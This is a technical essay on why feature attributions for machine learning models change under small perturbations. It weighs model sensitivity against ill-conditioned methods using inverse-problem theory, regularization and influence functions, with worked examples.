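# Unstable Feature Attributions: Model Sensitivity or an Ill-Conditioned Method?

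## Feature attributions and two reasons they can change

A feature attribution is a vector with one number for each input feature, scoring how much that feature contributed to a machine learning model's prediction. The features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a loan application. Engineers use these scores to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. A clinician might investigate, or even biopsy, the part of a scan that the attribution marks as the reason for a cancer diagnosis. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives this example and shows how easily the marked region can move.

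In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give a clear example of the problem. They took a photograph that a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, classified as a bull mastiff. Then they searched for a slightly altered copy whose attribution differed as much as possible relative to the size of the alteration. The copy is mostly indistinguishable from the original by eye. The network labels both pictures "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two attributions look nothing alike when drawn as heatmaps.

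The heatmap could have changed for two reasons. The network's behaviour may change quickly around that photograph, in which case a correct attribution has to change too. This is model sensitivity. Or the network may respond to the two pictures almost identically, and the attribution method magnified a tiny difference, as an ill-conditioned calculation magnifies rounding errors. An engineer who believes the first explanation would examine the model and perhaps retrain it, while one who believes the second would change the method. Both explanations can be partly true of the same heatmap.

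### The methods

Write $f(x)$ for the number the model gives to the prediction under study, usually its score for one class, and $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The simplest attribution method is the input gradient:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. A heatmap of these rates is called a saliency map, and the bull mastiff maps are examples. The gradient is known to miss some features that matter. If the score rises as a feature grows and then levels off, the gradient is zero on the level part, even though the feature produced the whole increase.

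Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to repair this. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

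Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide the whole change in the prediction among the features.

Shapley values do the same division by a rule from cooperative game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set $S$. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how far the prediction jumps when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders:

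$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula does not define a model's output when only some features are known. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which takes $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Calculating the scores exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, so the paper's Kernel SHAP method samples subsets and estimates the scores by weighted regression.

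LIME also works by regression. It switches parts of the input off at random, records the outputs, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, whose coefficients serve as the attribution:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered inputs $z$ that are close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. SHAP and LIME are both removal-based methods, since they score a feature by how the prediction changes when the feature is withheld.

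Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks, whose later layers hold coarse grids of activations called feature maps, $A^k$. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part: $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

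$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The methods differ in how much access to the model they need, whether they involve randomness, and what the user has to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts all six in the same notation, which makes the differences easy to compare.

| Method | Needs from the model | Random step | Main settings |
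|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | gradients | none | which output to differentiate |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | none | baseline, number of steps |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs only | sampled subsets | how to fill in withheld features, number of samples |
| LIME | outputs only | sampled alterations | weighting $\pi_x$, penalty, number of samples |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and feature maps | none | layer |
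| SmoothGrad | gradients | sampled noise | noise level $\sigma$, number of samples $n$ |

### Four things that can vary

An attribution can change when someone alters the input, retrains the model, reruns the method with different random numbers, or chooses different settings. Researchers call all four "instability."

The source of a change is clearest when only the random seed differs. If two runs of LIME on the same model and input give different results, the difference comes from the method. Drawing more samples is a simple way to reduce this variation, but it takes more compute. When Shapley values are estimated from $M$ random orderings of the features, their variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. The input gradient has no random step, so it does not vary across seeds.

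Changing a method's settings can change the question it answers. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with baseline $(1, 0)$. Both answers are correct. The second explains the step from $f(1,0) = 0$ to $f(1,1) = 1$, in which only $x_2$ changed.

Retraining usually produces a different function, which may justify different attributions. But if two networks have different weights and still give the same output on every possible input, Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give them identical attributions. They call this property implementation invariance, and both the gradient and Integrated Gradients have it.

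We learn very little about three of these four things from a study that varies only the fourth. Consider a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input, so it stays the same when a test changes the input or the attribution method's random seed. Now suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost always equal in the training data. One training run may settle on $w = (1, 0)$ and the next on $w = (0, 1)$. The two models make nearly the same predictions, and each attribution is correct for its own model, but the attributions have no feature in common. Tests that vary only the input would not detect this difference.

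The tests also differ in what they can show about the cause. Variation across seeds comes from the method alone, but perturbing the input may also change the model's behaviour, so the resulting variation can reflect both the method and the model. Much of the research on stability relies on this second kind of test. The literature review in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) consists largely of measures that perturb the input.

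### Measuring the change

Three measures recur. The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used to find their bull mastiff, is the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input, over all points within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \|x - y\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the denominator and defined maximum sensitivity within a radius $r$:

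$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

If both measures use the same radius $r$, maximum sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio. The third measure, top-$k$ overlap, depends only on how the features rank. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features at $x$, the overlap between inputs $x$ and $y$ is $|T_k(x) \cap T_k(y)| / k$.

A small model shows how these measures behave. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a neural network can compute with a single ReLU as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $x = (1.00, 0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $y = (0.99, 1.00)$ the output is also 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The attribution changes by $\sqrt{2}$ and the input by $0.01\sqrt{2}$, so the ratio for this pair is 100. The nearest points across the line $x_1 = x_2$ are about half as far from $x$,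 so the ratio there approaches 200. Maximum sensitivity at $x$ within a radius of 0.02 is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the top-1 overlap between $x$ and $y$ is zero.

If the starting point is $(1.000, 0.999)$ instead, the worst ratio rises to 2,000, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1.41. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their measure. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump, which makes the ratio unbounded, but the size of the jump is finite. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a low maximum sensitivity does not guarantee a continuous attribution.

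If a withheld feature is replaced with zero, the Shapley values for the first pair of inputs are $(0.505, 0.495)$ at $x$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$ at $y$, and the ratio is 1. The measured instability is a hundred times smaller than it was for the gradient, although the model and inputs are the same. The top-1 overlap is still zero because the two features swapped ranks, but only by a small margin. The gradient is also working correctly. It measures which feature the output would respond to if that feature changed slightly, and the answer does switch between $x$ and $y$. Shapley values measure how much credit each feature deserves compared with an input of zeros, and by that measure the features are nearly tied at both points. So whether "a correct attribution has to change" depends partly on what the attribution is meant to measure.

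A method that returns the same vector for every input does perfectly on all three measures, with a Lipschitz ratio and a maximum sensitivity of zero and an overlap of one, but it explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure, and add that some sensitivity may be proper to an attribution because the model is itself sensitive. The first two measures also depend on scale. Multiplying every attribution score by ten increases them tenfold, so comparisons between methods with different score ranges mean little without some normalisation.

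Maximum sensitivity is still in use. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for document-reading models, estimates it from random perturbations of the input. A random sample can miss the worst point, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true maximum. Averaging over the sample is more lenient still. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses both the maximum and the average, because an acceptable average can conceal one large deviation.

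### The same label is not the same behaviour

Many experiments on instability keep only the altered inputs that leave the predicted label unchanged. An unchanged label does not show that the model processed both inputs the same way, because the class scores, gradients and internal activations can all change without changing the label. A change in the attribution is therefore not necessarily due to the method.

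Even an unchanged score is weak evidence. For a smooth model and a small step $\delta$,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x + \delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A step at right angles to the gradient leaves the score where it was, to first order, and nothing in these equations keeps $H\delta$ small. The bull mastiff's two probabilities differ by 0.0001. That pins down one number and leaves the gradient free.

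In practice, a network's gradients can change while its predicted class stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line between two images so similar that a person cannot tell them apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. A network's internal representation can also change. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane, then perturbed the test points without changing their predicted class. In the network's internal representation, some perturbed points were far from the originals and among points of the other class. They argue that attributions should differ between such points, and propose measures that divide the change in the attribution by the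 change in the model's representation or output.

### Where researchers put the blame

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) proposed a typology of explanation failures. Some failures occur when users misread explanations, and others come from the system. A system's explanation is misleading if the model's prediction is wrong or if the explanation is unfaithful to the model. The other system failures are contradictions. Explanations are competing when parts of a single explanation conflict, unstable when one method gives conflicting explanations in a situation that should be stable, and incompatible when different methods, or the same method under different settings, give conflicting explanations.

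Bove and colleagues found that the literature is split on unstable explanations. Some papers treat instability as a technical fault in the method that should be fixed, while others attribute it to the model, whose local behaviour may change abruptly. Bove and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on self-explaining networks for both views. They also suggest that instability may come from the user, whose idea of which cases are similar may not match how the model treats them.

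The definitions in their typology favor attributing instability to the model. They count an explanation as unstable only on the assumption that it is already faithful, and they treat methods with a closed formula, such as those based on gradients, as faithful by design. Under those definitions, an abrupt change in the gradient can never be attributed to the method. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that consequence. They added random noise to 512 ImageNet photographs, shifting each pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. They write that saliency "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity" at both inputs, and they attribute the fragility to the network.

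Smilkov and colleagues also saw fluctuating derivatives, and suggested that they might be "essentially meaningless local variations". If so, an average over the neighbourhood would describe the network better than the gradient at a single point. The two groups could agree on every derivative in the network and still disagree about whether the model or the method is to blame for the instability, because they expect different things of an attribution. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the gradient sound if it is the correct derivative at that input.

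## Attribution treated as an inverse problem

The mathematics of inverse problems helps to state the disagreement between Ghorbani's and Smilkov's groups. Solving an inverse problem means inferring an unknown cause from its observed effects. Geologists do this when they infer the density of underground rock from gravity readings at the surface. Calculating gravity from density is routine, but when inferring density from gravity, a small error in the readings can cause a large error in the density. With attributions, the observed effects are the model's outputs and the unknown cause is the vector of feature scores.

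Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

### The data, the unknown and the forward map

For the gradient, the data are the model's outputs around the input and the unknown is the slope. The forward map, which leads from the unknown back to the data, is integration. Nayak (2020), in *A New Regularization Approach for Numerical Differentiation*, writes the problem for a function of one variable as

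$$\int_a^x \varphi(s)\,ds = f(x) - f(a)$$

and solves for the slope $\varphi = f'$. Anyone who knows the slope everywhere can add it up to get the outputs. Differentiation has to undo that sum.

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one near the input. Here the data are the outputs $y_j = f(z_j)$ at a set of altered inputs, and the unknown is the surrogate's coefficient vector $w$. The forward map multiplies $w$ by a matrix $Z$ whose rows describe the altered inputs, which gives the surrogate's predictions $Zw$. Without a penalty term, the best-fitting coefficients solve

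$$Z^\top \Pi Z\, w = Z^\top \Pi\, y$$

where $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each altered input its weight.

Existence is the least troublesome of the three conditions. The model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, but software returns a value there by convention. A linear surrogate almost never matches every output of a nonlinear model, so LIME uses the closest fit, which always exists but may be poor.

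A critic could reject this framing of attribution. The engineer has the network's full formula and can calculate its gradient without inferring anything. The Shapley formula also gives the scores directly from $v$. The choice of unknown is also disputable. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls the explainability problem vague as it stands and adopts one of several ways to make it concrete: the scores should divide up the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. An engineer who asks for the slope at the input has chosen a different unknown, and one of these problems can be well-posed when the other is not.

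### Similar outputs, different slopes

Take a smooth function $f$ of one variable and add a small, fast ripple:

$$f_n(x) = f(x) + \delta \sin(nx), \qquad f_n'(x) = f'(x) + n\delta\cos(nx)$$

The outputs of the two functions differ by at most $\delta$, but their slopes differ by up to $n\delta$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the outputs differ by at most 0.001 and the slopes by up to 10. Increasing $n$ widens the gap between the slopes without limit, so Hadamard's continuity condition fails. This happens because the forward map, integration, divides the amplitude of a ripple of frequency $n$ by $n$, so undoing the integration multiplies it by $n$.

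Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Numerical differentiation by the polynomial-exponential basis*, use this example to explain why anyone who differentiates noisy measurements needs regularization. The simplest regularizer is the step size $h$ in the estimate $(f(x+h) - f(x))/h$. If each measurement is off by at most $\delta$ and the second derivative is at most $M$ in size, the error in the slope is at most

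$$\frac{2\delta}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2}$$

The first term comes from the noise and grows as the step shrinks. The second is the bias from treating a curve as a straight line, and it grows with the step. Their sum is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$. For $\delta = 0.0001$ and $M = 1$, this gives a step of 0.02 and an error of at most 0.02. With a step a hundred times smaller, the noise alone can shift the estimated slope by 1.

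Nguyen and colleagues instead regularize by writing the data as a sum of basis functions and dropping the high-frequency terms. They tested this on $\sin(4x)$ with random errors of up to 20% and recovered its first derivative to within about 3%. The method works because the true function is smooth and the noise is rough. The same cut-off would delete a fast ripple that belonged to the function itself. Nayak notes that regularized derivatives in general can come out over-smoothed, especially when the true function has sharp edges or jumps.

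Neural network software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network and returns the exact derivative, up to rounding. Unlike estimating slopes from noisy outputs, this involves no step size to choose and no measurement error to magnify. But two networks with nearly equal outputs can still have very different exact gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply the ripple to a classifier's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its gradient by up to $m\epsilon$ for each feature. They also say that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so noise left over from random training can dominate the gradient.

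Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can match on infinitely many individual predictions and still have very different gradients. The ripple, for example, is zero at every multiple of $\pi/n$, so $f$ and $f_n$ agree exactly at those points, which are also where their slopes differ most.

The dispute between model sensitivity and an ill-conditioned method centres on what counts as data and what counts as noise. Suppose a trained network computes $f_n$, and two engineers agree on its derivatives. The first takes the network as it is, including the ripple. The data are then exact, the gradient is correct, and the rapid changes in the attribution are model sensitivity. The second thinks that training determined the outputs only to within about $\delta$ and left the ripple behind by accident. On this view, the outputs are noisy data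 about the behaviour the network learned, recovering the slope is an ill-posed problem, and exact differentiation solves it without regularization.

The second engineer's view has some support, because training usually optimizes for correct outputs and doesn't directly constrain slopes. But the ripple is also part of the network that will be used in practice. How much it matters to a user depends on the size of the changes they care about. In the example above, the slope of 10 keeps its sign over a distance of only about 0.0003, in which the ripple moves the output by at most 0.002. Someone asking what would happen if an applicant's income rose by 5% can ignore it.

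*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reweights the gradients along the path of Integrated Gradients, with the aim of suppressing noise while preserving genuine model sensitivity. Any method that does this has to assume something about how noise differs from genuine sensitivity, and that assumption can't come from the derivatives alone.

Removal-based methods avoid this particular problem because they use the model's outputs, not its slopes. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two values of $v$. If the ripple changes each value of $v$ by at most $\delta$, it changes each Shapley value by at most $2\delta$, however fast it oscillates.

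### Two nearly identical features

A problem can satisfy all three of Hadamard's conditions and still magnify errors badly. Suppose a surrogate has two features that almost always rise and fall together. Its weights solve $Gw = b$, where the Gram matrix $G$ holds the average products of the features with each other, and $b$ holds the average product of each feature with the model's output:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.99 \\ 1.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

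The only solution is $w = (1, 1)$, so the features matter equally. If the right-hand side changes by about half a percent, to $(2.00, 1.98)$, the solution becomes $(2, 0)$ and the second feature doesn't matter.

The eigenvalues of $G$ explain this. The eigenvalue is 1.99 in the direction $(1, 1)$, where both weights move together, and 0.01 in the direction $(1, -1)$, where one weight rises as the other falls. Solving the system divides each part of $b$ by its eigenvalue, so an error in the second direction grows a hundredfold. The condition number, $1.99/0.01 = 199$, is the largest factor by which solving the system can amplify a relative error. The example reaches this limit exactly, since a relative change of 1/199 in the data causes a relative change of 1 in the weights. Errors in the first direction have little effect. If the right-hand side had moved to $(2.00, 2.00)$, both weights would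 have become 1.005.

The two solutions make nearly the same predictions. The mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.02, while the mean squared prediction of the first is 3.98. The data determine the sum of the weights very well but constrain only weakly how it is divided between the features, which is what an attribution is supposed to measure.

Tikhonov regularization, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared error of the fit. The weights then solve

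$$(G + \lambda I)\,w = b$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the eigenvalues become 2.09 and 0.11, and the condition number falls from 199 to 19. The change in the data now moves the weights from about $(0.95, 0.95)$ to $(1.04, 0.86)$, a shift of 0.09 in each weight instead of 1. LIME's penalty term $\Omega$ has the same effect when it penalises squared coefficients.

To see what the penalty does in each direction, let $s_i$ be the eigenvalues of $G$ and $u_i$ the matching unit eigenvectors. The regularized solution is

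$$w_\lambda = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda} \cdot \frac{u_i^\top b}{s_i}\; u_i$$

The first fraction is the filter factor, the share of the unregularized solution that regularization keeps. It is 0.95 in the direction $(1, 1)$ and 0.09 in the direction $(1, -1)$. Regularization therefore shrinks the sum of the weights by 5% and the difference between them by 91%, whether that difference came from noise or from the model.

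Suppose the model uses only the first feature, with weight 2. The regularized surrogate's weights are then $(1.04, 0.86)$, a bias that attributes almost half the effect to a feature the model ignores. More samples will not correct this bias as long as $\lambda$ stays the same. If the true weights are $(1, 1)$, the bias is only 0.05 per feature. Whether regularization improves the answer depends on whether the true weights are small and similar, and the person who chooses the penalty has to get that assumption from another source.

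The strength of the damping can vary by direction. *Differential Spectral Damping Gap Adaptive Regularization for Ill-Conditioned Kernel Methods* (2026) damps a direction heavily when the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is small, and lightly when it is large. This largely preserves directions that seem reliable, but the user must now choose both the maximum damping and how quickly it decreases as the gap grows.

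An engineer can also avoid the ill-conditioned matrix by sampling the two features independently, as many removal-based methods do. The Gram matrix then has no large off-diagonal entries, and the weights become easy to estimate. But many of the sampled inputs combine feature values that never occur together in reality, and the model's outputs on such inputs may be unrelated to its behavior in use.

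### Different models, same predictions

Push the correlation between the two features to its limit, so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every realistic input. Consider the family of models

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On realistic inputs the second term is zero, so every model in the family gives the same output. The gradient of $f_c$ is $(1 + c, -c)$, which is $(1, 0)$ for $c = 0$, $(0, 1)$ for $c = -1$ and $(101, -100)$ for $c = 100$. Realistic inputs determine how the output changes when both features rise together, which is at a rate of 1 for every $c$. They don't determine the rest of the gradient, because it describes steps away from the data. The same thing happens with real images if they fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values.

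Each $f_c$ still has exactly one gradient, so Hadamard's uniqueness condition fails only if the unknown is a fact about behaviour on realistic inputs. Sundararajan et al.'s implementation invariance requires identical attributions for networks that agree on every possible input. It does not settle the matter here because these models differ on some inputs.

Shapley values can have the same ambiguity. If withheld features are set to zero, the scores at the input $(1, 1)$ are again $(1 + c, -c)$, because the calculation uses the model's outputs at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Lundberg and Lee instead define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features. Because $x_1$ determines $x_2$, this calculation uses only realistic inputs. If the average output is zero, the scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for every model in the family, including $f_0 = x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$. Like the Tikhonov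 penalty, this definition produces a single stable answer by splitting the credit evenly.

Srinivas and Fleuret found a kind of non-uniqueness that doesn't depend on which inputs are realistic. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the softmax and cancels. The loss and its gradient also stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be any vector at a given input.

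For example, suppose a two-class model has logits $x_1$ and $0$. Its probabilities depend only on $x_1$, and the gradient of the first logit is $(1, 0)$. If we add $5x_2$ to both logits, the probabilities still depend only on $x_1$, but the gradient of the first logit becomes $(1, 5)$. A heatmap of that gradient would mark $x_2$ as more important. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce two such models. Srinivas and Fleuret list Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad among the many methods whose creators used the gradients of individual logits.

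Taking the gradient of a probability, or of the difference between two logits, removes this ambiguity because neither gradient depends on $g$. The gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero when the network is confident, but the gradient of a logit difference avoids this problem. Neither choice removes the ambiguity that arises away from the data.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients look so orderly in practice if they could be almost anything. They hypothesize that the logits carry information about which inputs are typical of each class, as well as what separates the classes. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and added a term to the loss that encouraged the logits to carry this information. The gradients became more structured and did better in tests that perturb pixels. Training the network to discourage it had the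 opposite effect. If the hypothesis is right, a heatmap of logit gradients partly shows what makes a picture look like a typical dog, whereas most users want to know why the network chose "dog" over "wolf".

### Influence functions and damping

Calling a gradient the solution of an inverse problem takes some interpretation. Influence functions solve one literally. They attribute a prediction to training examples, where the methods so far attribute it to input features. The question is how the prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining once per example is far too expensive, so the method approximates the result with

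$$\tau(z, q) = \nabla f_q^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

Here $\nabla L_z$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $z$, $\nabla f_q$ is the gradient of the prediction under study, and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. All three are taken with respect to the network's parameters.

The formula requires a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this condition, because their Hessians often have zero or negative eigenvalues and training rarely runs until the loss stops falling. The standard fix is to replace $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, often after swapping the Hessian for a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) calls adding $\lambda I$ Tikhonov damping, the same operation that stabilised the two-feature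 regression.

Damping can change which training example ranks as most influential. Let the Hessian be the Gram matrix from the regression and the prediction's gradient be $(1, 0)$. Example A has the loss gradient $(1, 1)$, and example B has the much smaller gradient $(0.1, -0.1)$, which lies along the eigenvector with the small eigenvalue.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
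| 0 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Without damping, B is twenty times as influential as A. The order switches at about $\lambda = 0.21$, and at $\lambda = 1$, A is more than three times as influential as B.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in real networks in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They retrained 50 models on random subsets of the training data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the order of the models' outputs. In one experiment, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score on this test. The best values of other settings, such as the training epoch from which they took the model, varied across datasets and models. The results depended more on $\lambda$ when they kept more gradient dimensions, which brings the matrix closer to having zero eigenvalues.

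Too much damping can reduce accuracy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, split the solution into parts with high and low curvature, and found that the low-curvature parts, which damping removes first, were essential for good influence estimates. Combining a more accurate solver with an average over several trained models raised the correlation with retraining from 0.25 to 0.6 for a convolutional network. The two studies are compatible, because too little damping lets the smallest eigenvalues dominate the answer, while too much removes useful information. In the experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues, accuracy often rose with $\lambda$ up to a point and then fell.

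An engineer may also add damping without meaning to. Iterative solvers approach $H^{-1}\nabla L_z$ step by step, and they recover the directions with large eigenvalues first. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the share of the solution recovered in a direction with eigenvalue $s$ is

$$1 - (1 - \eta s)^T$$

With the two eigenvalues from the example and $\eta = 0.5$, one step recovers more than 99% of the solution in the first direction, while a hundred steps recover only 39% in the second. Stopping early therefore acts as a regularizer, and the number of steps takes the place of $\lambda$.

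$\lambda$ is hard to set from theory. Penalizing large parameters during training keeps the eigenvalues of a convex model's Hessian above a floor, which bounds the error of influence functions. But the penalty is usually tiny in practice, so the bound is very weak, according to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), and earlier experiments found that influence functions were more accurate than the bound suggests. Wang, Deng and colleagues tried setting $\lambda$ at a fixed position in the list of eigenvalues, but this did not work consistently. They developed a rule that needs no retraining and usually gave good results, though they used retrained models to confirm this. Feature attributions have no reference as widely accepted as retraining, so the noise level in SmoothGrad, which also acts as a regularizer, is harder to check.

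Damping also changes which effect the method estimates. As $\lambda$ grows, $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking approaches the one from the plain product $\nabla f_q^\top \nabla L_z$. That product estimates the effect of a single extra training step on example $z$, while the undamped formula estimates the effect of training to a new optimum. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects on a logistic regression model small enough for both to be calculated accurately, and found that the rankings were nearly uncorrelated. They call this a specification mismatch, since each ranking is correct for the effect it measures, and distinguish it from approximation error, where a method estimates its intended effect inaccurately.

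A moderate $\lambda$ gives an answer between these two. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) offers one interpretation of $\lambda$. In its Bayesian version of influence, the corresponding setting controls how strongly the parameters must stay near their trained values. So damping can be a reasonable assumption about how far retraining would move the model, but earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite shows that the standard repairs shift the target away from the effect of leaving one example out.

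### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these problems as statistical ones that extend beyond feature attribution. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately left out a standard statistical correction and, as a result, found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate with uncertainty and stated assumptions.

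In this framework, a researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation $e$ minimises the average error over questions $q$:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ gives})\big]$$

Under the inverse-problem framing, saliency maps, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are all additive surrogates, whose scores should reproduce the model's output relative to a baseline. A critic could object that a gradient was never meant to reproduce the output.

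The paper distinguishes four failures. Estimation error is variation across seeds, samples and settings. Misspecification means that even the best allowed explanation fits the model poorly. An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible ones fit equally well. The fourth failure is measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. The first three roughly correspond to Hadamard's conditions. An ill-conditioned problem magnifies estimation error, misspecification means that no exact solution exists among the allowed explanations, and non-identifiability means that the solution is not unique. The fourth has no counterpart because Hadamard's conditions apply to a problem that has already been specified.

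Regularization can reduce estimation error. In the two-feature regression, it made the weights eleven times less sensitive to errors in the harmful direction. It also adds bias, which may be worth accepting if the errors are large. When the variation comes from random sampling, drawing more samples also reduces it, without adding bias.

Misspecification can make an attribution useless even when it is stable. Suppose a model computes $x_1 x_2$ and each feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The best linear surrogate gives both features a weight of zero, which is stable with enough samples but explains none of the model's behaviour. A penalty on large weights would make this answer steadier when samples are few, but it could not improve the fit. The paper recommends reporting the error that remains after the best fit, which would expose the problem.

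When explanations are non-identifiable, regularization picks one and hides the rest. For the family $f_c$, a small Tikhonov penalty always selects the weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the result doesn't show that $(1, 0)$ fits the realistic inputs just as well. The paper accepts restrictions of this kind as the main remedy when the data leave many explanations open, provided that researchers report them as assumptions. Otherwise it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

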